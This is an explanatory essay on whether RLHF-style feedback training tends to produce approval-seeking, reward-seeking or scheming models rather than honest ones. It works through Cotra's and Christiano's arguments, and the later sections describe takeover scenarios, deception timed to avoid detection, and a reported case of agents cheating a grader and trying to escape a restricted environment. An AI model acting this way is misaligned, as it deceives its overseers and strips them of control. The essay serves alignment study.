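# Whether approval-seeking is an easier target for feedback training than human values

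## What feedback training rewards and what "easier to learn" means

Feedback training adjusts an AI model so that it more often produces outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the chatbots in common use have gone through some version of it. Because the scores depend only on outputs, two models with different goals that give the same answers get the same scores. Writers on AI safety have therefore argued over which goals the method tends to produce. One candidate is the goal the developers and raters intended. Another is approval-seeking, in which the model aims for the raters' good opinion, whether or not it is deserved. Some writers think training produces approval-seeking more easily. Others think the reverse, or doubt that a trained model must have a single goal.

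### From text prediction to scores

Training starts with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It can continue almost any document, but that is a different task from following an instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions.

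The team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Using a set of some 13,000 prompts with answers that the contractors had written, the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also acted as raters. For each prompt in a set of 33,000 they ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, and a ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

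−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the prompt, y₁ the output the rater preferred, y₂ the other output, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) a function that turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is thus the log odds that a rater would prefer one output to the other. A lead of 1 amounts to a prediction that raters choose that output 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 to a prediction of 88%. Only differences carry meaning. Adding ten to every score would change nothing.

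Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the basic version the quantity to be raised is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to response y, π₀(y|x) the probability under the model that had only imitated the contractors, and β a constant. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the imitating model. The team added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a model finds responses that the reward model scores too generously. The 31,000 prompts for this stage came with no human labels: the reward model stood in for the raters.

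Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the scores were a rough summary of opinion, since two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not equate those preferences with human values in general.

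Later pipelines keep this outline and add more graders, which are whatever scores an output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals at once. Developers ask whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. For a time, one signal came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI says this feedback can favour agreeable answers. Other graders involve no person at the moment of scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by running tests on the model's code. Developers also use a language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward.

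### What a score records

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks the model to confirm this for a school talk. One response politely says that it is not visible and explains why. Another confirms the claim, says something kind about the talk, and adds a plausible remark about the wall's length. A rater who holds the same belief, or who has two minutes and no reason to look it up, may well choose the confirmation. The resulting dataset entry records that confirmation beat correction on this prompt, but not that the rater wanted a true answer and would have chosen differently with an encyclopedia at hand. A reward model fitted to many such entries scores confirmation above correction, and reinforcement learning then makes confirmation more common.

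Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people and reward models both sometimes choose a well-written answer that matches the user's view over a correct one. Scores can also differ from what developers want because raters misunderstand a request or because of the instructions they are given. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged requests that other people had written, so they could misread what the user wanted. The team also told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even though it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness and put those first in the final evaluations.

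### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, offered an analogy for the problem in a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, *Cold Takes*. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs, without CVs or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or meets the letter of the instructions. Some are schemers, who have their own plans and want access to the money. The child can ask applicants for strategies and pick the one that sounds best, or let each applicant run the company for a while and see who seemed to do best. A capable applicant of any of the three kinds can do well on both tests.

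The child stands for the people training a model, and the applicants for the models that training might produce. A saint has the intended goal, a sycophant pursues human approval, and a schemer performs well in training as a means to some later goal of its own. Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make money. A sycophant in that job might put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent for as long as the scheme lasts. The analogy can mislead because applicants come to an interview with their motives already formed, whereas training builds a model's motives, if it has any, through many small changes.

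Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) draws a finer distinction. A model that developers reward for collecting gold coins might come to value gold coins, which would make it what Carlsmith calls a training saint. It might instead come to value doing well by the reward process, which would make it a reward-on-the-episode seeker. An episode is roughly the stretch of activity over which training pushes the model to do well. If coins were the only gold things in training, the model might also come to value gold objects in general. A training saint values whatever the process in fact rewards, so it isn't a saint in Cotra's sense if raters reward the wrong thing. Carlsmith adds that a real model may well have a mixture of these motives.

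The goals lead to the same behaviour as long as raters judge correctly, but to different behaviour where raters cannot, as with a question that people get wrong, a proof too long to check, or a program with a well-hidden flaw. In these cases a saint gives its honest answer, while a sycophant gives the one that will look right. Whether a model that behaves well on checkable work also behaves well on the rest therefore depends on which goal training has produced. In Cotra's account of the debate, optimists expect that rewarding honest answers to checkable questions will probably produce a model that is honest on the others too. Pessimists expect the opposite, and regard saints as an unnatural result of training.

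### Sycophancy, reward hacking, approval-seeking and reward-seeking

Cotra uses "sycophant" for a model whose goal is approval, but most research on sycophancy studies a behaviour, which is affirming a user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only in cases that called for correction, qualification or resistance, because a model ought to affirm a claim that is true. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses other measures, some of them cruder, including how often a model drops a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure, how often it mirrors a user's opinions on philosophy or politics, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. All of these measures score behaviour, so a model with a fixed habit of agreeing with whatever the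 user has just said would have high rates on every one, even if it had no goal of pleasing anybody. And a model that did have approval as its goal would stop flattering if its raters checked facts and disliked flattery.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the developers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. Flattery can also be reward hacking when it fools raters into giving a high score. A flattering answer that the grader marks down is still sycophantic, but it is not reward hacking.

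The claw system had no idea that it had raters, but reward-seeking requires something like that idea. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model may value the grader's verdict for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so a schemer that plays along in training is a reward-seeker too. They allow this degree to vary with the setting, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but never in ordinary chat.

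Neither high reward nor cheating is evidence of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". This raises the score, but the model can do it by rote, without considering how the scoring works. A model that does seek reward may never cheat if the grader is good, because only honest work would score well.

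Approval-seeking and reward-seeking are the most similar of the four, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats Cotra's sycophant as a central case of the reward-seeker. They differ when the grader is not a person. A model that reads a test script and writes code to satisfy it is tracking reward, though no one's opinion is involved. A model that wanted people's approval might choose not to exploit a scoring bug if it expected them to be annoyed when they found out. Evidence for one of the four is therefore not by itself evidence for another, and to show reward-seeking, researchers need to test whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader.

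### Three meanings of "easier"

Cotra explains "easier" with an invented object, the thneeb. A neural network sees many red thneebs, all of one shape, and must then choose between an object of that shape in another colour and a red object of another shape. People tend to choose by shape, while networks usually choose by colour. Both rules fit every training image, so the training data can't explain the network's choice. Cotra says the colour rule is easier for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that makes small changes to a network's weights, to find, for reasons nobody really knows. Carlsmith uses "ease" to mean whatever change SGD will in fact make, roughly the direction in which reward rises most steeply. That makes it true by definition that training produces the easiest goal. An argument that approval is easier therefore needs something more specific, and the literature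 contains three candidates.

A goal may be easier to learn because it **earns more reward**. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. If some tests are faulty, a model that aims only at correct code scores lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests and writes what the reward model scores highly. Cotra's argument that rater mistakes favour approval-seeking uses "easier" in this sense. Reward alone doesn't always determine which goal a model learns, because several goals can tie for the highest reward. In the same example, a reward-seeker, a competent schemer and a well-tuned bundle of narrow habits all reach the maximum. Training also stops well short of the maximum in practice, so a model may still learn a goal that earns slightly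 less reward.

A goal may also **take fewer bits to specify**, which means it has a shorter description length. A simplicity prior is a starting assumption that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. In its standard form, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so a goal that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as likely. Christiano's argument that predicting people is simpler than answering honestly is an argument of this kind. The size of the advantage depends on what is being described. Mallen and Shlegeris note that past discussions usually considered the goal by itself, not the whole arrangement of weights that would pursue it. Carlsmith points out that a capable model will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward whatever its goal is. A simpler goal may then save only the difference in bits between pointing to one existing concept and pointing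 to another.

A goal may also be easier to learn because training **reaches it sooner** from where the pretrained model starts. Once SGD has found a rule that fits, as with the red thneebs, little pushes it toward a different one. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that many current models probably finish training without trying certain hacks that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. How much the starting point matters is unsettled. If SGD can reach the best-scoring or simplest model from anywhere, the order in which it finds goals doesn't affect the result. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter.

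A toy model in the 2026 essay *Physics of RL* shows how training can reach one behaviour first even when another earns more reward. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about reward in a given attempt, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on ordinary skill. Its expected reward is ps + (1 − p)l. If training adjusts the log odds of p by following the gradient, the push towards reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(s − l). If s is 0.9 and l is 0.5, reward-seeking has a large advantage, but the push also depends on how common it already is. A model that reasons about reward in one attempt out of ten gets a push about ninety times as strong as a model that does so in one out of a thousand. Ordinary skill keeps improving while the push is weak, and if l reaches 0.9 before p has grown, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stays rare.

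## Cotra's argument that rater mistakes favour approval-seeking

People who score a model's outputs make mistakes, many of them predictable. Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that a capable model would earn more reward by exploiting these mistakes than by being honest, and that training would push it to do so.

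Cotra makes this argument through a story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. It first trains Alex to predict data and imitate people, then trains it with reinforcement learning on maths puzzles, games, programming, factual questions and business advice. Some rewards come from automatic measures such as game scores, but most of the important ones depend on human judgment. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks.

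### The argument in steps

Her reasoning can be laid out as six premises:

1. Developers train a model with human feedback on diverse tasks, and the method keeps working as models and tasks grow, until copies of the model can do scientific research on their own.
2. Such a model understands the world broadly and can make creative plans for goals it has not met before.
3. It has situational awareness. It knows that it is a model in training, and it knows a good deal about how its raters think.
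4. Raters make systematic errors, so on some training tasks a deceptive output scores higher than an honest one.
5. The model therefore earns more reward by "playing the training game" than by honesty. It makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to evaluators, and knowingly disregards their intent where that raises reward.
6. Training pushes a model towards the behaviour that earns more, and will find this one.

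Cotra makes two further assumptions. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies build the most powerful models they can and do not pause before the models could overpower humanity. The second, "naive safety effort", is that the companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She adopts these assumptions to find out what would happen without special countermeasures, and doesn't claim that either is true. She concludes that if both hold and the training method scales, a takeover is more likely than not. In the comments below the piece, she gave a lower overall estimate, putting the probability of "doom from AI" at about 25%.

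Cotra argues that the model would develop situational awareness because evidence about its situation would be everywhere. Many of its tasks involve people, and one of the most valuable is machine learning research, which it can't do well without understanding how developers train models. Developers will also tell the model what it is, because that makes it a better assistant. Cotra compares such a model to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking.

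To illustrate rater error, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding the discovery than by announcing it. Cotra would be surprised if today's raters had no comparable blind spots. Besides lying outright, a model can seem more hardworking or thoughtful than it is, as a barista earns better tips by acting more charming. It can also recommend quick fixes whose harms appear later, or improve the results people notice while weakening protection against rare disasters.

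### A gap of twenty points

As an invented example, suppose a training set has 1,000 questions, the model gets a point for each answer the raters approve, and the raters are wrong about 20 of the questions. A model that always tells the truth scores 980, while one that tells the raters what they already believe scores 1,000. If Magma hires better raters who are wrong about only five questions, the honest model scores 995. With perfect raters, both models score 1,000. The honest model never gets the higher score, because the truth never earns more points on a question than the answer the raters believe.

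A model gains the extra points only if it can predict its raters' mistakes. Suppose it spots k of the 20 mistakes, but on m other questions it wrongly predicts that the raters hold a false belief and gives the false answer. Its score is 980 + k − m, which is lower than an honest model's when m exceeds k. The argument therefore requires situational awareness, which is why Cotra applied it to future models rather than to those of 2022.

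Honesty and approval-seeking would tie only if the training data contained no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would get more reward. Cotra thinks developers would need very clever methods or extraordinary caution to achieve that. Even then, she thinks the model would more likely end up playing the training game, but she doesn't defend that claim.

Cotra also believes opportunities for dishonesty are more common than the example suggests. In reply to a reader, she said that a model could do slightly better on practically every complex task by thinking about the reward and being a little less than fully forthright. For instance, it might play down a small failure or put its effort where raters will look.

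### From earning more to being learned

Cotra separates the fifth premise from the sixth in a footnote. When she writes that training "incentivizes" the training game, she means that playing it gets more reward than other behaviour. She treats whether training would lead a model to play it as a separate question.

Scoring 1,000 in the example doesn't require an interest in approval. A model could answer honestly on 980 questions and repeat a learned falsehood on the other 20, or it could have come to share the raters' beliefs. These models would differ from an approval-seeker only on new questions. Whether training favours approval-seeking depends as much on how widely the raters' mistakes are spread as on how many there are. If the mistakes are few and confined to familiar topics, training can teach the model each exception separately. If nearly every task offers small opportunities to gain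 from mistakes, as Cotra thinks, there are very many exceptions, and a general habit of asking what will score well covers them all. In the *Appendices* to her argument, she adds that this habit is more useful the more often a model meets unfamiliar situations.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned in the comments whether reward would become a goal. Cotra answered that her claim was about behaviour. She expected training to favour models that work out how to get the most reward, but was agnostic about whether they would value reward itself or some complicated mixture of things. Her argument therefore does not show that training produces approval-seeking in the strict sense, since a schemer would also play the training game.

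Cotra does think it would be rash to count on training to miss the higher-scoring strategy. Gradient descent would have to be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet too weak to find an obvious way to score higher. But even a powerful method can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, as Mallen and Shlegeris's point about untried hacks suggests. Cotra would have to reply that a model that knows this much about its raters is bound to try it eventually.

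Cotra considers three reasons why training might produce an honest model even though honesty gets less reward. One is that honesty is more natural. A model that reports what it believes needs only one set of beliefs, whereas a deceptive model has to keep track of a second set for its audience, and people find elaborate lies tiring. Cotra grants that this could be decisive if honesty got almost as much reward as the alternative, but she expects it to get significantly less. She says that most people are seldom in situations where lying would benefit them greatly, and that those who are, such as undercover agents, often manage to lie. Her reply depends on the size of the gap in reward. In the example, the honest model gets 98% of the available reward, which many people would call almost as much, so a modest natural advantage for honesty might be enough.

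A second reason is that **early lessons may persist**. Early in training, a model tries clumsy tricks that raters catch and punish, and it may stay averse to trickery even when it could get away with it. Similarly, most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't look for chances to steal. Cotra replies that many other inclinations, such as curiosity or a dislike of sameness, also go with doing well early on, so there is no particular reason to expect an aversion to trickery. She also doubts that such an aversion would survive steady rewards for deception. She thinks the comparison with a child fails too, because a pretrained model has already read a great deal about reinforcement learning and may settle on maximising reward almost at once.

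Ivan Vendrov, another reader, defended a version of this objection. He argued that gradient descent moves through a nearly continuous series of models, and that it would be very surprising if one step brought a large increase in capability. A model's first deceptions would therefore be clumsy, and raters would punish them. A further commenter replied that a model might avoid this punishment by considering deception, judging that it wasn't yet good enough at it, and waiting until it was. But the same commenter acknowledged that this works only if the model is already trying to get reward. The reply doesn't explain how the model came to seek reward.

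The third reason is that **gradient descent generalises surprisingly well**. Theory once suggested that it would get stuck on poor solutions to complicated problems, and that networks with more parameters than training examples would memorise those examples and fail on new ones. Neither prediction proved reliable, so some researchers also place little trust in theoretical predictions of bad behaviour. Cotra answers that gradient descent has succeeded at producing models that score well, in training or on similar tasks afterwards, which gives no reason to expect good behaviour when it would not earn a high score.

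### Better raters, varied tasks and punishment

Many proposed remedies are meant to reduce the rater mistakes that a model can exploit. In one that Cotra discusses in the *Appendices*, the model talks to young pupils while older pupils judge its honesty, then talks to the older pupils while still older ones judge, and so on. The model might learn that someone better informed is always watching, and tell the truth to be safe. But Magma will run out of better-informed people, and a situationally aware model would know this. It could behave as though the best available raters were always present, and exploit only the mistakes that even those raters make.

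Asking the model to act like a very wise person has a similar flaw, because ordinary people still judge whether the answer sounds wise. Requiring the model to justify its claims should work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations take little effort and settle the question. In economics or policy, the evidence is much more open to interpretation, and the most persuasive argument isn't always the correct one. Cotra also considers debate, in which models attack each other's arguments until only simple claims remain for people to judge. The one systematic investigation she knew of, which used people in place of models, found that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

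More diverse training is meant to rule out wrong lessons. Cotra cites an experiment in which a system trained to collect a gem in a maze, where the gem was always yellow, went on to chase yellow things. Gems of many colours would have made the intended rule easier to pick out. Varied raters might likewise cancel out one another's errors. In the earlier example, suppose there are three panels, each wrong about 20 of the 1,000 questions, with five mistakes common to all three and the other 15 unique to each panel. A model that can't tell which panel is rating it does best by telling the truth except on the five shared mistakes. It then scores 985, against 980 for full honesty, so the advantage over honesty shrinks from 20 points to five. A model that recognises the panel from its questions can still score 1,000. Cotra expects models to pick up such cues, and thinks some tactics, such as flattery,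 work on nearly everyone. Diversity could also make the problem worse by giving the model more practice in working out unfamiliar situations.

Developers can also go back and punish deception when they discover it. Suppose that on a question the raters get wrong, an auditor who knows the truth checks the answer with probability q, corrects the reward and deducts c points for a lie. Honesty then earns q points on average and lying earns (1 − q) − qc, so lying earns more only if q is below 1/(2 + c). With a penalty of eight points, checking one answer in ten removes the advantage of lying. Penalties can therefore work for mistakes that somebody will eventually notice, but if the auditors share the raters' mistake, q is zero and no penalty makes a difference. Cotra therefore expects punishment to teach a model to avoid deceptions that people might uncover and to wait for opportunities to deceive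 them undetected. For example, if the model's research turned up a security flaw that no human could have known about, it could infer with fair confidence that the opportunity was not a trap.

When a reader suggested that cleverer scoring might make honesty nearly optimal, Cotra agreed that the problem didn't look impossible. She mentioned giving raters AI assistants, asking the same question in different ways to check for consistency, and choosing questions that people are confident about. She wrote that such methods would reduce the gap, though probably not to zero. Combined with progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, they might lead gradient descent to favour honesty overall. The natural advantages of honesty, which she dismisses when the gap is large, can matter when it is small.

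### What would change her mind

Cotra says that a flaw in the argument itself would do the most to change her mind. She gives two examples in the *Appendices*: a better argument that benign behaviour is especially natural for gradient descent, or a better argument that models carry habits rather than goals from training into deployment.

Cotra also describes an experiment that would probably change her views a lot if it succeeded many times across different domains. Researchers would first show that a pretrained model can recognise the colour red. They would then reward it for approaching red objects, but correctly predict beforehand that it will do something else, such as approach purple objects because purple-seeking is more natural for gradient descent. This test is much harder to pass than the one with thneebs, because a model that approaches purple objects forgoes reward, whereas the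 network in the thneeb test lost no reward by preferring colour. Cotra asks for this because she reads the optimists as claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short.

Optimists could reject that description. They can expect training to often stop short of the highest reward without predicting how, just as Cotra can expect a model to exploit raters without predicting which lie it will tell. In the comments she offered a different test, which she thought sceptics would consider unfair. Researchers would use any method to train a model to pursue red things, then reward it at length for pursuing blue ones, and see whether it still pursued red things. If it did, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest when training rewarded dishonesty.

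Cotra gave little weight to experiments on 2022 models because those models lacked the situational awareness to play the training game. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to learn whether humans are dangerous. Her reason for discounting experiments is much weaker now. OpenAI has described what it calls metagaming, in which models reason about feedback or oversight outside their assigned task. It cautions that it may be hard to tell whether a model that does this cares about the feedback for its own sake or as a means to something else.

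### When human control weakens

An approval-seeking model with little power tells white lies and slants its answers to match its evaluators' politics. Cotra points out that students, advertisers and politicians do this all the time, and she doesn't regard it as an existential threat by itself. She worries about the same goal in a model that has become far more capable than its raters.

In the story, Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies improve the chips and software they run on, and before long people can't follow the details. The reward now depends on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising or people seem better off. A reward-seeking model's next step would depend on what it takes reward to be. If it cares about a number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre and edit the number. If it cares about people entering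 a high score, it could take them hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could feed them invented records, or change their beliefs more directly with drugs or brain surgery. Craving a boss's good opinion is an ordinary motive in an employee, but Alex would have far greater means of acting on it.

Cotra thinks the model would have a reason to attempt a takeover because raters can't give the maximum reward all the time. If they did, better work would earn no more than worse work and training would stop teaching anything. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1, where r is the average under human control, f is the average after a failed takeover, and p is the chance of success, after which the model gives itself 1. An attempt then has the higher expected reward when p + (1 − p)f > r. If r is 0.9 and f is 0, the chance of success must exceed 90%. In this illustration, a model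 could behave well for a long time and then stop once its chance of success was high enough, with no change in what it wants. Cotra would see this as training generalising well, since the model would be doing what training had taught it to do.

How much a model would gain from a takeover also depends on the period over which it counts reward. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the piece, thought it would be easier to train a model to care about near-term results, which would leave Alex more short-sighted than the people running Magma. Cotra replied that developers will want to revise rewards once they see how the work turned out. A model trained on revised rewards learns to care about the final reward, whenever somebody records it. This reply is plausible for research that takes months to evaluate, but it relies on an assumption about training that doesn't follow from rater error alone.

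Cotra expects trouble even if the model doesn't seek reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting companionship, money and prestige. Training might likewise leave Alex with drives that have some connection to reward but look strange to people. She argues that, whatever those drives are, copies of Alex could satisfy them better if humans didn't control their work and keep adjusting their minds. Good behaviour in the lab wouldn't show that the drives were kind. A model that wanted to help people would have lost reward by being straightforward, so it too would have had to play the training game. She allows that a wish to help is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips, because helping people raises reward early on, but so do many other drives.

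This part of the case has less support than the part about rater error. It requires drives broad and long-term enough to make power useful, and a collection of habits tied to particular tasks might not meet that condition. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Redwood Research discusses a middle case, using "fitness-seekers" for a wider class of models that want reward or something close to it. It considers fitness-seekers more likely than schemers and easier to defend against early on, but thinks wildly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

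### The argument since 2022

In February 2026 Cotra returned to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and the host, Rob Wiblin, went through the warnings she had given there two and a half years earlier. She had expected models to flatter people, to learn to hide bad behaviour when developers tried to train it out, and to scheme more as reinforcement learning became more important. Wiblin thought all of these now seemed much bigger issues, and Cotra thanked him without giving her own assessment. Learning to hide misbehaviour supports her 2022 argument better than flattery does, because it is closer to what she predicted and flattery can arise without situational awareness.

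By August 2026 Cotra was a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and had helped to investigate an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* (2026) she said the agents had a detailed idea of what the grader would do, considered several hypotheses about how it worked, and made backup plans for fooling it. She called their drives "in many ways alien from humans", but thought it silly to avoid talking about their motives and goals. She said that, according to OpenAI's report, training had directly reinforced some of the behaviour, including certain attempts to break out of a restricted environment. Training could not have directly reinforced the whole plan, because the agents had never carried out anything like it during training. Cotra compared this mix of reinforced and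 new behaviour to human instincts combined with a general ability to plan.

The agents' performance on the test would not affect their further training, so Cotra's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why they cared about the score. Cotra replied that a model that tried hard only when it believed it was in training would be useless to customers, so its developers would start again until they had one that kept trying. If she is right, the way companies select models helps score-seeking persist outside training. The incident fits her sixth premise better than anything available in 2022. But the agents were trying to satisfy an automated scorer and, she said, barely thought about humans at all, so the incident is evidence of reward-seeking rather than a desire for anyone's approval.

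Other reports from 2026 describe a similar tendency in less dramatic settings. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current models are fairly generally inclined to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that more capable models exploit their graders in more sophisticated ways, and that cheating that succeeds in training reinforces further cheating. Cotra's argument would predict both. But Rogero found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

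## Christiano's argument that predicting people is simpler than answering honestly

Cotra's argument depends on rater mistakes, since an honest model loses no reward when its raters are always right. In 2021 Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a worry that would remain even if raters made no mistakes. A model trained on people's answers might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what people would answer. Both rules give the same output on every question that people get right, so they get the same score. Christiano suspected that predicting people takes fewer bits to specify than answering honestly.

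### The intended and instrumental policies

Christiano's example is a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. It learns to match training answers that people supply. To do this well, it needs a world model, an internal account of the people and objects in the scene and how they behave.

The intended policy adds a translation between the world model and natural language, so it answers a question about Alice by finding what the world model predicts and putting that into words. The instrumental policy instead uses what the world model contains about the people who write the training answers to predict what they would write, and gives that as its answer. Suppose the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow and that nobody watching the video would notice. The intended policy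 reports the blackmail, while the instrumental policy leaves it out even though it uses the same prediction.

Neither policy requires the model to want approval. Christiano used "instrumental policy" for any policy that games the training objective, and he thought the idea made sense even when it is unclear whether the model has goals. His argument therefore bears most directly on whether models track what earns a high score, not on whether they want a high score.

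Christiano chose this target because, in his experience, many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalise in the intended way. He wanted to find the simplest case in which models don't generalise that way.

### A difference of 9,000 bits

Both policies contain the same world model, so its length cancels out of the comparison. They differ in the length of the instructions for getting from the world model to an answer. A good enough world model already includes people and the process that produces the training data, so the instrumental policy only has to point to one fairly simple part of it, namely what those people put in the dataset. The intended policy has to encode the rules that connect internal states to words, and the meanings of words involve a lot of detail that doesn't compress.

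Christiano illustrated this argument with invented figures. Suppose the world model takes a trillion bits, the instrumental policy needs 1,000 more, and the intended policy needs 10,000 more. Both policies include the world model, so under a simplicity prior only the 9,000-bit difference affects their relative probability, and the instrumental policy starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

His other reason was human error. As in Cotra's argument, a mistake that the model can predict favours the policy that copies it. To illustrate, suppose each policy allows a 1% chance that the label on a yes-or-no question will contradict its answer. Each contradiction then carries a penalty of log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and each match carries almost none. If people make one predictable mistake in every 1,000 labels, the honest policy's penalty for them is about 6,600 bits over a million labels and 66,000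 over ten million, while its disadvantage in length stays at 9,000 bits. In a large enough dataset, the errors therefore matter more than the difference in length. Christiano concluded that if developers keep collecting labels with occasional mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end at the instrumental policy, however strongly it favoured honesty at the start.

### Two heads and two kinds of label

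An obvious remedy is to find questions that ordinary labellers get wrong and label those correctly. With the same 1% allowance, each corrected label reduces the human-predictor's 9,000-bit lead by about 6.6 bits, so about 1,360 of them would cancel it.

But better labels on their own change only which people the model learns to predict, because people also produce the corrected labels. Christiano imagined a careful process in which people consult extra footage, many witnesses and AI assistants, and supposed that predicting it would take 2,000 bits. A policy that predicts these careful labellers would match every corrected label and still be 8,000 bits shorter than the honest policy.

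Christiano therefore tried to remove honest answering's disadvantage before using the corrections. In his proposal, the network has one world model and two "heads", small components that each turn the world model's state into an answer. One head answers honestly and the other predicts what a person would answer. Training first specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. It then fills in the other half so that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people have answered correctly.

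Requiring agreement reduces the number of bits needed because most ways of specifying the people would produce people who use words wrongly. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these ways would produce people who use language as the honest head does. The requirement rules out the rest, so training no longer has to use 10,000 bits to exclude them. The first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes N/2 − 10,000, for a total of N + 1,000, the same as the instrumental policy alone. An ordinary simplicity prior can't easily exploit this reduction, because the finished model would have to repeat a computationally intensive search whenever it answered, so Christiano moved the search into training.

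Agreement can at best refund what the honest head cost, so it produces a tie. The corrected labels are there to break it. The careful process supplies some examples on which quick labellers go wrong, perhaps a tenth as many as there are in the set used to check agreement. His figures then give these totals:

| What produces the answers | Cost of heads | Saved by agreement | Total | Fits the corrected labels |
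|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of quick labellers | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 | No |
| Prediction of careful labellers | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 | Yes |
| Honest head alone | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 | Yes |
| Honest head, paired with a predictor of quick labellers | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | Yes |

The honest pair is now the shortest candidate that fits all the data, by 1,000 bits, provided three conditions hold. First, predicting the careful labellers must take more bits than predicting the quick ones. Christiano hoped this would follow if the careful process used AI systems as large as the model. Second, a pair of heads that predicts the quick and the careful labellers must not save more than 1,000 bits by agreeing, or it would be the shortest candidate instead. Third, the labels must contain no errors that the model can recognise as errors.

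Christiano was fairly hopeful about that last point. If a labeller overlooks a chair hidden behind another object, and the model doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label does no harm. He suggested having people compare pairs of answers, with the model helping to explain how they might be mistaken, and recording a judgment only when they are confident that one answer is better.

Christiano called the whole set of assumptions somewhat heroic, and thought almost all of the proposal's specifics were relatively unlikely to hold up over the long term. He also didn't know whether the problem was one of the core difficulties of alignment or a fairly unimportant special case.

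### Ways to cheat the agreement test

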